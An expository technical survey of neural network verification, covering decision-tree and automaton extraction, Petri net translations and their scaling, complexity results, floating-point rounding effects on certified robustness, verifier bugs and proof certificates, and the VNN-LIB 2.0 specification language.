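*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes Trepan, a program that approximates a trained network with a decision tree, in which each path is an if-then rule. Trepan runs the network on new inputs and uses its outputs as labels, so the lower branches never run out of examples. Fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network. On four tasks, including heart disease diagnosis and DNA sequence analysis, it ranged from roughly 86% to 96% of test cases.

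Recent theoretical work uses the network's internal values as well as its outputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) considers networks that implicitly compute a decision tree. It assumes that a weighted sum of the internal values shows whether an input follows a given path from the top of the tree. Under this assumption, an algorithm can recover the tree in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Before relying on this result, an engineer would need evidence that the particular network meets the assumption.

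*Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) extends this approach to algorithms that repeat the same local step across a graph. A single decision tree is a poor target for these algorithms because it must contain every repetition separately. If the local step is a tree of depth r and the algorithm repeats it l times, the computation needed to extract one flat tree can reach the order of 2^(rˡ), which is about 134 million for r = 3 and l = 3. The paper therefore extracts a smaller graph neural network, which can reuse the same step.

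### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates its internal values after each symbol. Its natural readable counterpart is a finite automaton, which has a fixed list of states and a rule for moving between them. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2018) adapts a classic learning algorithm to extract an automaton from a recurrent network. The algorithm runs the network on chosen strings, builds a candidate automaton, and must then check whether the automaton is equivalent to the network. An exact check is impractical, so the method compares the automaton with a second, coarse model that groups similar internal values of the network. When the two models give different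 results for a string, the method runs the network on that string to determine which model to correct.

For networks trained on seven small benchmark languages, the extracted automata matched the intended languages exactly. The method also found errors in a network trained to recognize email addresses, which had classified every training and test example correctly but accepted some strings without an "@".

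### Proofs about a surrogate

A surrogate is a model that stands in for the network during analysis. If it computes the same function as the network, a proof about its outputs also holds for the network. If it only approximates the network, the proof may not hold, but an engineer can still check a counterexample by running the network on that input.

For example, suppose the specification requires an alarm whenever B and C are both on. The alarm rule satisfies this for every input, but the neuron does not fire when B and C are on but A is off. If A happened to be on in every test case with B and C on, the measured fidelity would be 100%, but the proof about the rule would still not hold for the neuron.

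More testing can lower the bound on how often the surrogate and the network disagree, but it cannot show that they always agree. By the same arithmetic as for failure-free flight hours, agreement on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs gives 95% confidence that they disagree on less than about 0.03% of inputs drawn in the same way. For black-and-white images of 784 pixels, 0.03% of all possible images is still more than 10²³² images, which may include the dangerous ones.

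A proof about the surrogate g carries over to the network f if the engineer can bound the difference between their outputs on all the chosen inputs. If f and g never differ by more than ε on those inputs, and g never exceeds c − ε there, then f never exceeds c. But proving the bound requires verifying a statement about f itself, which the surrogate was supposed to make unnecessary.

Verification is similarly incomplete when it searches only part of the input space. Nolte and colleagues consider checking a digit classifier only along the few directions in which images vary most. Any counterexample they find is real, but finding none does not rule out counterexamples in other directions.

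They propose changing the network that goes into service. They argue that a neural network is the product of approximate training and is valuable only for its accuracy, so engineers may alter it if it stays accurate enough. In their version, a fixed step compresses each image into a few numbers, and a small network classifies those numbers. With six numbers, changing every pixel by at most 0.015 (on a scale from 0 to 1) changes each number by at most about 0.3. If the small network gives the same class for all changes of up to 0.3, the whole system is robust to those pixel changes.

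This restores the proof but reduces accuracy. The original network classified 91% of test images correctly, compared with 74% for the version with six numbers and 46% for the version with two. Keeping about a tenth of the original 784 dimensions raised accuracy to 90%, but the decision structure had already grown from 51 nodes to about 4,600 between the two-number and six-number versions.

The loss can be much smaller on other tasks. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural networks that play games and control simple systems. They proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they replaced.

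Once the tree is deployed in place of the network, its fidelity to the network no longer matters. A tree that disagrees with its network on 10% of inputs may be the better controller if the network was wrong on most of them. The tree needs its own performance tests, and the network is only a source of training examples.

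## How size and checking cost grow with the network

The Newcastle team's Petri nets represent a network with six weights. Whether the method could work for larger networks depends on both the size of the Petri net and the number of markings it can reach. The size is the number of places, transitions and arcs that a computer has to store, while the number of reachable markings affects how much a tool may have to search. A net can be small enough to store and still have far too many markings to search.

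### An estimate for handwritten digits

Tarraf and colleagues estimated how large their training net would become for bigger networks. They divided its 92,211 elements by four, because two inputs and two hidden neurons make four input–neuron pairs, and got about 23,053 elements per pair. They then multiplied this figure by the number of weights in the bigger network. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 output neurons, the result is

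(128 × 784 + 128 × 10) × 23,053 ≈ 2.34 billion elements

Their highest estimate is 6.8 billion, for a network with 1,024 inputs and two hidden layers.

The estimate grows linearly with the number of weights, although the paper calls this growth a "combinatorial explosion". Doubling the hidden layer to 256 neurons doubles the estimate to 4.69 billion elements. The formula also counts weights inconsistently. The small exclusive-or network has four weights into the hidden layer and two into the output neuron. The formula divides by only the four but multiplies by a count that includes both kinds, so for this network it would give about 138,000 elements instead of 92,211. Dividing by six gives about 15,400 elements per weight and 1.56 billion elements for MNIST. A well-equipped computer could store either number of elements.

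### Adding up 784 products

A neuron with more inputs has more possible sums, so it needs a larger sum segment. The estimate leaves this out because it assumes that a larger net only needs more copies of the same segments. Chan and colleagues write that their design extends to any number of inputs, but they show the sum segment only for two, where it has to cover four combinations of products. Listing every combination of 784 products would take 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) transitions for each hidden neuron.

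A designer can avoid this by adding one product at a time. After j products, the running total has j + 1 possible values. The next product has two, so the next addition needs 2(j + 1) transitions. Adding n products therefore takes

4 + 6 + … + 2n = n(n + 1) − 2

transitions. This gives 4 for two products and 784 × 785 − 2 = 615,438 for 784 products, which also need 308,502 places for the running totals. With their arcs, the sums for 128 hidden neurons would add about 355 million elements to the training net. That is a moderate increase, but the sums grow with the square of the number of inputs, while the rest of the neuron grows only in proportion to it.

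A more compact design would count the positive products in binary. A segment that adds three one-bit values and outputs a two-bit result needs eight transitions, and 774 of these segments plus a few smaller ones can count 784 products. The design needs about 6,200 transitions per neuron, but its trace shows binary digits instead of sums.

The sums matter far more in a net that only runs inference. The exclusive-or inference net has 126 places and transitions, while the training net has 20,841, about 165 times as many. The table extends both nets to the MNIST network, assuming black-and-white pixels.

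| Net | How it adds the products | Places and transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Copies of the two-input segments (Tarraf and colleagues' formula) | 530 million |
| Inference | Copies of the two-input segments | 2.1 million |
| Inference | One product at a time | 120 million |
| Inference | Binary count | 3.3 million |

The figures for copied segments are too low for a working net because they omit most of the addition. The training formula also ignores that, with ten output neurons, the gradient for a hidden neuron's weight combines contributions from all ten and can therefore take values other than −1, 0 and +1.

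### From size to the number of markings

A 1-safe net with P places has at most 2ᴾ markings. The exclusive-or inference net has 66 places, so this limit is about 7 × 10¹⁹, but its arcs allow at most 51 markings in the calculation on one input.

The number of markings grows much faster than the net, which is known as state explosion. In the MNIST network, the hidden layer calculates 100,352 products for each image, and they can occur in any order. Any subset of them may be complete at a given moment, so a single image has at least 2¹⁰⁰³⁵² possible markings, a number with more than 30,000 digits.

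Unfolding solves this part of the problem because it leaves concurrent events unordered. If the net adds one product at a time, the unfolding for one image has about 203,000 events, one for each product, addition and sign.

Unfolding does not help with the choice of image. In the loader that Chan and colleagues describe, a transition called *features_ready* starts the calculation once every input has a value. Each input gets its value from one of two events, and the unfolding keeps their histories separate. It therefore contains a copy of *features_ready* for each combination of input values, or four copies for exclusive or and 2⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST. MPSAT can't cut any of these histories short, because the input values stay recorded in the net until the run ends, so each copy leads to a different marking. Checking all images this way would take at least as much work as running the network on each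 one. Even with all but ten pixels fixed, the unfolding would have 1,024 copies of *features_ready* and about 208 million events.

### Worst-case results for neural networks

Complexity theory describes how the time or memory needed to solve the hardest instances of a problem grows with their size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all the others.

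*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) proves that, for networks of rectified linear units, it is NP-complete to decide whether some input meets one set of linear conditions while its output meets another. The proof uses the list of the neurons' phases as the certificate, because fixing the phases leaves only a linear problem to solve. The 2017 Reluplex paper used the input itself as the certificate, but it didn't show that a suitable input can always be written with few enough digits.

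To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, the proof turns logical formulas into networks. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, give a compact version. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause a ∨ ¬b ∨ c becomes

max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), where s = a + (1 − b) + c

which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise. Another neuron adds up the values of all n clauses, subtracts n − 1 and replaces a negative result with 0, so it outputs 1 only if every clause is true. Asking whether the network can output 1 is then the same as asking whether the formula can be true.

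However, real-valued inputs can satisfy clauses that contradict each other, as a = ½ does with a ∨ a ∨ a and ¬a ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬a. The network therefore needs an extra check on each input, such as requiring ½ − |x − ½| to be zero, which is true only when x is 0 or 1. According to Sälzer and Lange, the problem remains NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and one output, and for networks whose weights and biases take only three values.

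*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a verification problem for binary networks is also NP-complete, but gives a polynomial-time algorithm for an easier one. The algorithm checks whether an image's classification stays the same whatever the colour of a uniform patch covering part of it. As the colour value varies, the sum in each first-layer neuron changes linearly and crosses zero at most once, and the output can change only at these crossing points. With 128 such neurons, there are at most 128 crossing points and 129 ranges between and around them, so testing 257 colour values is enough. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels has 576 possible positions in an MNIST image, so all of them could be checked with 148,032 runs of the network.

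There has been some confusion about how hard it is to verify quantised networks, which store each number in a few bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that the problem is PSPACE-hard and concluded that it is harder than verifying real-valued networks. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

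Alsmann and colleagues reply that the extra difficulty comes from the specifications, which were written in a logic that can refer to individual bits. Their own theorems point to a narrower cause, since verification is NP-complete even with such specifications if the network is already quantised. It becomes PSPACE-hard when the user supplies the number of bits as a separate input, because a few digits can then specify very high precision. For example, "1,000,000" has only seven digits but requires million-bit arithmetic. This matters little in practice for networks that use 8 or 16 bits.

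### Worst-case results for Petri nets

*Complexity Results for 1-safe Nets* (Cheng, Esparza and Palsberg, 1995) proves that reachability in 1-safe nets is PSPACE-complete. Checking reachability takes only polynomial memory. A program can store the current marking, with one bit for each of the P places, and a step counter of similar length. It guesses each transition to fire and gives up after 2ᴾ steps, because any longer run must repeat a marking. A standard theorem shows that a program can do the same without guessing, using only polynomially more memory.

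A small net can be hard to check because it can run for a very long time. For example, a 33-bit counter with one place for each value of each bit has 66 places, as many as the exclusive-or inference net. Each bit has a transition that changes it from 0 to 1 and all lower bits from 1 to 0. At most one transition is enabled at a time, so the net has no concurrency and no choices, yet it takes about 8.6 billion firings to count from all zeros to all ones. Cheng and colleagues proved that reachability is PSPACE-complete even for nets that never have more than one enabled transition.

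Inference doesn't involve such long runs because each calculation occurs once per input. If the designer removes the weight tokens (whose read arcs count as loops) and the loop that resets the loader, the inference net becomes acyclic. Reachability for acyclic 1-safe nets is NP-complete, as is checking the neural network directly.

An acyclic net also offers a way around the unfolding. A marking M is reachable from M₀ exactly when the equation

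M = M₀ + Cx

has a solution in non-negative whole numbers. Here x lists how often each transition fires, and C lists how much each transition changes each place. The equation has one unknown per transition, so it avoids the 2⁷⁸⁴ copies, although a solver may still need exponential time to find a solution or rule one out. The Petri net has then become a system of constraints, much like those that other verifiers use.

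The acyclic result does not apply to the training net, which carries its weights over from one example to the next. Its six weights together have 186 variable bits, so its structure alone does not rule out very long runs without a repeated marking.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

Verification is NP-complete, but a particular network may still be easy to verify. The proof by Sälzer and Lange suggests that a better measure of difficulty than size is the number of neurons whose phase is not fixed by the chosen set of inputs. With k such neurons, a verifier has to solve at most 2ᵏ linear problems, which is about a million for k = 20 and more than 10³⁰ for k = 100. If the inputs vary only a little, few neurons have an unfixed phase, even in a network as large as VGG-16.

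Two problems in the same class can also differ greatly in practice, as Jia and Rinard showed for binary and real-valued networks.

The difference between NP and PSPACE matters most for counterexamples. Checking a counterexample for a feed-forward network takes a single run of the network, but in a general 1-safe net even the shortest firing sequence that leads to the error may have billions of steps.

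### Making the nets smaller

Khomenko, Koutny and Yakovlev (2025), in *Distributed Places and Safe Net Reduction*, remove places without changing a net's behaviour. Suppose a net has to choose one of three pairs of concurrent actions: a₁ and b₁, a₂ and b₂, or a₃ and b₃. In the standard construction, each place is connected to one action from every pair, and there is a place for each such selection, which makes 2³ = 8 places. An action takes the tokens from all its places, so two actions that share a place exclude each other. The following four places are enough:

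{a₁, a₂, a₃}, {a₁, b₂, b₃}, {b₁, a₂, b₃}, {b₁, b₂, a₃}

Here, two actions share a place exactly when they belong to different pairs. If a₁ fires, it empties the two places connected to it, so only b₁ can still fire. For ten pairs, six places can replace 1,024.

The method examines only a group of places and the transitions connected to them, so it doesn't need to explore the markings. The reduced net takes less memory to store, but it has the same transitions and as many reachable markings as the original, so a search still has the same number of states. Researchers have applied an earlier version of the method to nets that model Tsetlin machines.

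Tarraf and colleagues recommend using templates and reusing segments. A program could store one product segment and generate the copies from it. Templates don't remove the bottleneck that Chan and colleagues identify, which is reachability analysis, because the generated copies still contribute to the markings. If all the neurons took turns using a single segment, the net would have fewer elements and fewer markings, but the neurons would no longer operate concurrently and the net would contain loops.

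Praveen and Lodaya (2011), in *Parameterized complexity results for 1-safe Petri nets*, found that reachability is easier to check when a net has a small core of places that includes at least one of any two places connected to the same transition. A nearly tree-like structure is not enough to make it easy. The Newcastle nets have no small core, because each weight has its own input place and product place connected to the same transition. The core therefore needs at least one place per weight, or at least 101,632 places for the MNIST network.

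### Merging states

Abstraction reduces the search by merging states that a proof may not need to distinguish. Some merges don't change the network's output. For example, the Petri net can stop counting once 392 of a neuron's 784 products are positive or 393 are negative, which removes about half the places for the running totals.

A coarser abstraction might keep only the sign of the running total. Adding −1 to a non-negative total could then give either sign, so the abstract net must allow both. If the abstract net can't reach a wrong output, neither can the original. But this abstract net could reach both outputs for almost any image, so checking it would prove almost nothing.

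The interval and linear bounds in constraint-based verifiers are also abstractions, but they keep more of the information needed for a proof. This is a major reason these verifiers can handle much larger networks.

### The largest networks so far

The approaches differ greatly in the networks they have handled and in what they established about them.

| Approach | Largest network | Result |
|---|---|---|
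| Petri net with training | 6 weights | Checked for deadlock and 1-safeness, then simulated |
| Petri net for inference | 6 weights | Proved correct for all four inputs |
| Decision tree (Affinitree) | 40 hidden neurons, about 400 weights | Exact tree for typical inputs |
| Decision diagram (BDD4BNN) | 200 hidden neurons, 784 inputs | Exact counts of errors near an image |
| Verifiers on vision transformers | 76,000 parameters | 123 of 200 specifications proved |
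| Verifiers on binary traffic-sign networks | 1.8 million parameters | Counterexamples but no proofs |
| Verifiers on VGG-16 | 138 million parameters | All 18 specifications proved, for small changes to an image |

Language models are far larger than VGG-16. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and by 2025 the largest models with downloadable weights had about a trillion, over 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The Newcastle translation would not apply to language models of any size, because their weights are not binary and their attention layers multiply activations by one another.

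The number of parameters is only part of the obstacle, even for constraint-based verifiers. A useful specification for a language model would have to cover many differently worded prompts instead of small changes to one input, and a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces allows 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts of 100 pieces. The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to language models. They have less than a ten-millionth as many parameters as a trillion-parameter model, yet even the best verifier did not settle all their specifications.

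## When a proof about the model holds for the deployed system

Verifiers and Petri net tools prove statements about a mathematical model of a network. The deployed system is a program running on a particular chip, in surroundings that the specification may describe imperfectly. A proof applies to that system only if the model matches the network, the chip's arithmetic matches the model's, the tool has no relevant bugs, and the specification expresses what the engineers want.

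### A theorem about the translation

Chan and colleagues checked all four inputs and showed that one Petri net is faithful to one network. Every other network would need its own check, and checking every input is impossible with 784 pixels. They therefore want to prove that, for every binary network and every input, the net built by their rules ends with a token in the place for the network's output. They propose to do this by structural induction, proving the claim for the input layer and then proving that it carries over from each layer to the next.

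The step from one layer to the next looks easy. Suppose a neuron receives exactly one token for each input, in the place for the correct value. Because the weights are fixed, each product segment has exactly one enabled transition, which produces the correct product. The sum segment then has one enabled transition for those products, and the sign segment has one for that sum, so the neuron produces one token, in the place for the correct activation.

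Chan and colleagues identify the convergence of concurrent segments as the key obstacle. The inductive argument above assumes that each layer finishes before the next one starts. In the net, however, one neuron may finish before its neighbour has calculated a single product, and the next layer can start multiplying as soon as the first activation arrives. There may therefore be no marking in which one layer is complete and the next has not begun, and the induction needs such a marking to continue.

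A standard argument about Petri nets can probably remove this obstacle. Once the loader has set the inputs, no two enabled transitions compete for a token, so firing one never disables another. Firing two enabled transitions in either order also gives the same marking. Swapping consecutive steps can therefore turn any complete run into one that finishes each layer before starting the next, without changing the final marking. The induction then has to cover only these layer-by-layer runs.

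The argument also depends on the loader waiting until the current calculation has finished. In the exclusive-or network, it only has to wait for the single output neuron, which cannot finish until every other calculation has. For a digit classifier with ten output neurons, the theorem has to require the loader to wait for all ten, because nine could finish while the tenth still held tokens from the current image. If the loader moved on then, the tenth neuron might combine products from two images.

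AI systems are making theorems of this kind much easier to prove. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025), off-the-shelf language models wrote code with a machine-checked proof that it met a formal specification on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus and 82% in Dafny, and models have improved a great deal since then. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop a theory of rounding errors in neural networks, with proofs in the proof assistant Rocq. Murray audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements, and Rocq checked the proofs. The translation theorem involves only a few kinds of segment, so it should be provable by the same method.

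People still have to read the definitions. If the theorem and the net both used the misprinted rule for Sign(0), the proof would succeed but apply to the wrong network. The theorem would also cover only the translation rules, so a separate program would have to check that a given net file follows them, for example by comparing its segments with the network's weights one by one.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

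Most verifiers treat weights and activations as real numbers, but hardware rounds them. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. The same sum in the order 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Repeated runs on the same processor can therefore give slightly different outputs, as *TAO* (2025) points out.

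Rounding matters most when a property holds only narrowly. In the earlier example with two hidden neurons, the verifier showed that the output never exceeds 1, and the specification allowed values up to 1.2. Rounding would have to add more than 0.2 to break that guarantee. If the specification had allowed values only up to 1, any upward rounding error could break it.

The organisers of the verification competition had to deal with such borderline cases. In earlier years they accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints within a fixed tolerance. Suppose the specification for the same small network requires f(x) ≤ 0.9 for every x from −2 to 0.9, and the network satisfies it. With a tolerance on the inputs, a tool could submit x = 0.90005, just outside the range, and have it accepted as a counterexample even though another tool had proved that the specification holds.

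Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then ran the network on that input with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violated the specification exactly, the counterexample was correct and counted against any tool that had reported a proof. If the output missed a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool received full points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools. In the example, a tool could submit x = 0.9 under this rule and score as many points as a tool that proved the property. The organisers call the rule a compromise because the reference program also rounds.

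Murray tested whether rounding can make a formally verified certifier give wrong results. The certifier compares the score of the winning class with that of each rival. If the gap between two scores changes by at most L per unit of change in the input, an input change of size ε cannot close a gap larger than Lε. With a gap of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the gap shrinks by at most 1.5, so the classification cannot change. The certifier does this calculation with exact fractions, but the network it certifies runs in 32-bit arithmetic.

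For three normally trained image classifiers, Murray found no false certificate for any test image at the usual values of ε. Failures appeared only for specially constructed inputs, with ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray then altered the weights to add a million to each neuron in the last hidden layer and cancel it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so finer differences are rounded away, and the errors grow when many such numbers are added. The altered digit classifier still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The altered networks for clothing (Fashion MNIST) and photographs (CIFAR-10) had 204 and 370 such failures.

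Murray's solution is to require a gap larger than Lε plus a proven limit on the rounding error. Also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic gives a tighter limit.

| Test set | Certified, assuming real numbers | Certified, allowing for rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
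| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

Each check takes a few milliseconds on a laptop, so there is little reason to ignore rounding for most of these networks, although the method certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers.

An attacker who knows where a network will run can do more damage. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid switches in a digit classifier that respond to the precision or order of its additions. One version had 98.11% accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another had 0.11% accuracy on a graphics processor when it classified images one at a time, and 98.11% when it classified ten at once. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the precision switch. All ten also missed the hardest order switch, although it did not activate in any of the eight environments they tried. Using exact arithmetic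 in the verifier would not help, because the network is harmless in exact arithmetic.

Both studies involved deliberate sabotage, not accidents with deployed products. They matter most to a company that buys a trained network from a supplier it does not fully trust. Szász and colleagues expect a practical remedy to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed precision and a fixed order of operations that the verifier follows exactly.

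Strictly binary networks avoid the problem because their sums are whole numbers, which 32-bit floating-point arithmetic adds exactly, in any order, up to 2²⁴. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) suggests quantised networks as a solution. But many binary networks rescale each sum with real numbers before taking its sign, so rounding can still flip the sign when the rescaled sum is close to zero. Two of the competition's three traffic-sign networks do this, and classified about 95% and 96% of German signs correctly. The third uses only binary parameters and classified 81.5% correctly, though it also received smaller images. Designers can often keep the effect of rescaling without the rounding by replacing each rescaled sign with a whole-number threshold before deployment.

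### Bugs in the verifier

Researchers prove their verification algorithms sound on paper, but the tools that implement them are large programs with bugs. Running the network on a false counterexample exposes the error, but a false proof can go unnoticed for years if nobody finds an input that refutes it. At the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every vision transformer instance, and no other tool could refute any of them. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

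Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs but to classify nearly everything around them correctly, so that the usual search methods would miss the planted errors. A tool that reports a proof for one of these inputs must be wrong. In one network, changing a planted input by about 0.0003 was typically enough to restore the right answer, while the specification allowed changes of up to 0.5.

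The test revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The first two made the same mistake with average pooling, which replaces each block of values with its average. Both relied on a library that handled the blocks as if they always lay side by side without overlapping. Agreement between two verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the failing cases.

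The SAT ReLU benchmark, by Edoardo Manino, can expose both false counterexamples and false proofs because the correct verdict is known in every case. It consists of 100 random logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, rewritten as networks of rectified linear units much as in the proofs of NP-completeness. All the networks are fully connected, so the benchmark would not have exposed the pooling bug.

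Competition scores are a poor guide to soundness when the true answers are unknown. SobolBox, one of the 2026 entrants, samples a network's outputs and searches for the largest and smallest. If it finds no violation, it reports the property as proved, although its developer describes these results as unsound. SobolBox reported 204 such results. The organisers recorded two incorrect results or missing counterexamples for it, compared with 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum, which use proof methods rather than sampling.

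A better safeguard is for the verifier to produce a certificate that a much simpler program can check. In the small network with f(x) = h₁ − h₂, take the half of the proof where x lies between 0 and 2. Here h₁ equals x and h₂ is at least x − 1, and a violation would need h₁ − h₂ to be at least 1.2. Written as upper limits, these conditions are:

h₁ − x ≤ 0

x − h₂ ≤ 1

h₂ − h₁ ≤ −1.2

Adding the three lines cancels every variable and leaves 0 ≤ −0.2, which is impossible. The certificate is the list of multipliers for the lines, here 1, 1 and 1. For conditions Ax ≤ b and multipliers λ, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) lists three things for the checker to confirm: no multiplier is negative, λᵀA = 0, and λᵀb < 0. The checker must also confirm that the two halves of the proof cover all inputs and that each condition follows from the network. The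 check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) recommends checking such certificates with exact fractions, so that the solver need not be trusted. Marabou's built-in checker instead uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). Researchers have since written a checker and proved it correct in the same programming language. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes it as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, and considers it nearly infeasible to prove a whole mature verifier correct directly.

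The main drawback is proof size, because a proof needs a certificate for every part that the verifier creates by splitting. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli et al., 2025) removes facts that the verifier learned but did not need. Its best method made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes proving the property for a smaller, merged network and separately proving that the merged network covers every output of the original. It does not yet measure how much this saves.

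Certificates like the one above assume exact real-number arithmetic, so even a correctly checked proof may not hold for the deployed system, which rounds. For the Petri nets, a certificate from the SAT solver inside MPSAT would cover only the last step of the verification. A bug in the program that builds the unfolding could leave out a reachable marking, and the solver would then correctly prove a statement about an incomplete model.

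### What a specification can express

Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give the competition's new specification language a formal grammar and an exact mathematical meaning, and they checked its consistency in the proof assistant Agda. Apart from a line with the version number, the query for f(x) ≤ 1.2 looks like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
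(assert (>= X[0] -2.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.2))
```

The assertions describe a counterexample, so the property holds if no input satisfies them all. If an engineer accidentally swapped the two input limits, the query would require x to be at least 2 and at most −2. No such number exists, so the solver would report "unsatisfiable", which looks like a proof. Running the query again without its last line would reveal the mistake. Chan and colleagues did a similar check when they confirmed that their Petri net could reach a correct output.

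The word "real" in a query explicitly allows the solver to ignore rounding. A query that uses "float32" instead is about 32-bit arithmetic, but its meaning still depends on ONNX, the standard file format for networks, which has no formal definition of its operations. A working group formed in 2024 to write a formal definition for part of the format, but it has not announced a release date. Roy and colleagues therefore list what such a definition must supply and leave the definition itself to be filled in later.

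A query can also refer to values inside a network, so an engineer can compare the hidden layers of two networks as well as their outputs.

VNN-LIB 2.0 can express comparisons and arithmetic on a network's numbers, but nobody knows how to define a pedestrian in these terms. Engineers usually verify robustness around pictures that a person has labelled instead. A proof of robustness shows that the network gives the same answer for all pictures close to the labelled one, but not that the answer is correct. On the particle physics task, Murray's method certified 76.76% of 500,000 test cases as robust after allowing for rounding. Only 59.13% were both robust and correctly classified, so about 88,000 cases had a valid certificate but a wrong answer.

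Several competition benchmarks are meant to cover more meaningful changes. One covers indoor camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a generator network draws road scenes with a car at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The specification requires the estimate to stay close to the chosen distance. This is much nearer to what a driver cares about, but the proof covers only scenes that the generator can draw, so it leaves out heavy rain if the generator never draws it. If the generator draws cars at the wrong distance, the second network can meet the specification by giving wrong estimates.

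Networks that take physical quantities as input, such as the level in a tank or the positions of two aircraft, largely avoid this difficulty unless another network has to estimate those quantities from camera images.

### Reading a trace with millions of events

The largest traffic-sign network has 1.77 million binary weights. The Newcastle translation does not yet cover the network's convolutional and pooling layers. If it did, the trace for one image would contain at least one product for each weight. Reading the trace at one event per second, eight hours a day, would take about two months. The reader would have seen every step without learning why the network recognised a stop sign, which is Creel's objection to treating a step-by-step record as an explanation.

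The best reply is that people rarely read large records from beginning to end. Chan and colleagues hope that designers will be able to generate a Petri net automatically and query it. For the digit classifier with 128 hidden neurons, a trace has about 203,000 events, but an engineer comparing two images could ask only which hidden activations differ and get at most 128 results. Searching a finished trace takes a single pass, so it avoids the state explosion that makes searching all possible runs hard.

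Such queries work well when the engineer knows what a correct run should contain. If a chip gives an unexpected output, a program can compare the chip's recorded values with the trace and report the first mismatch, so nobody has to read the events that match. The mismatch may come from a faulty circuit or a mistake in the translation. An engineer could use the same method to find out why the loss of the Newcastle training net diverged from the reference program's.

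Queries are less helpful for finding out why a network works. In the exclusive-or network, the answer "neuron 2 changed" is useful because neuron 2 gives −1 only when the first input is −1 and the second is +1, which is a pattern people can name. A hidden neuron in the digit classifier compares 784 pixels with 784 weights, and there may be no word for the pattern it detects. A list of 40 such neurons is short but explains little. A summary in ordinary language would be easier to read, but the person or AI system writing it has to interpret the neurons and may get them wrong. The summary would then be an approximate explanation, like those from LIME, even though the trace behind it is exact.

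Chan and colleagues did not test whether engineers with such traces find faults faster, or predict a network's behaviour better, than engineers with only a list of its activations.
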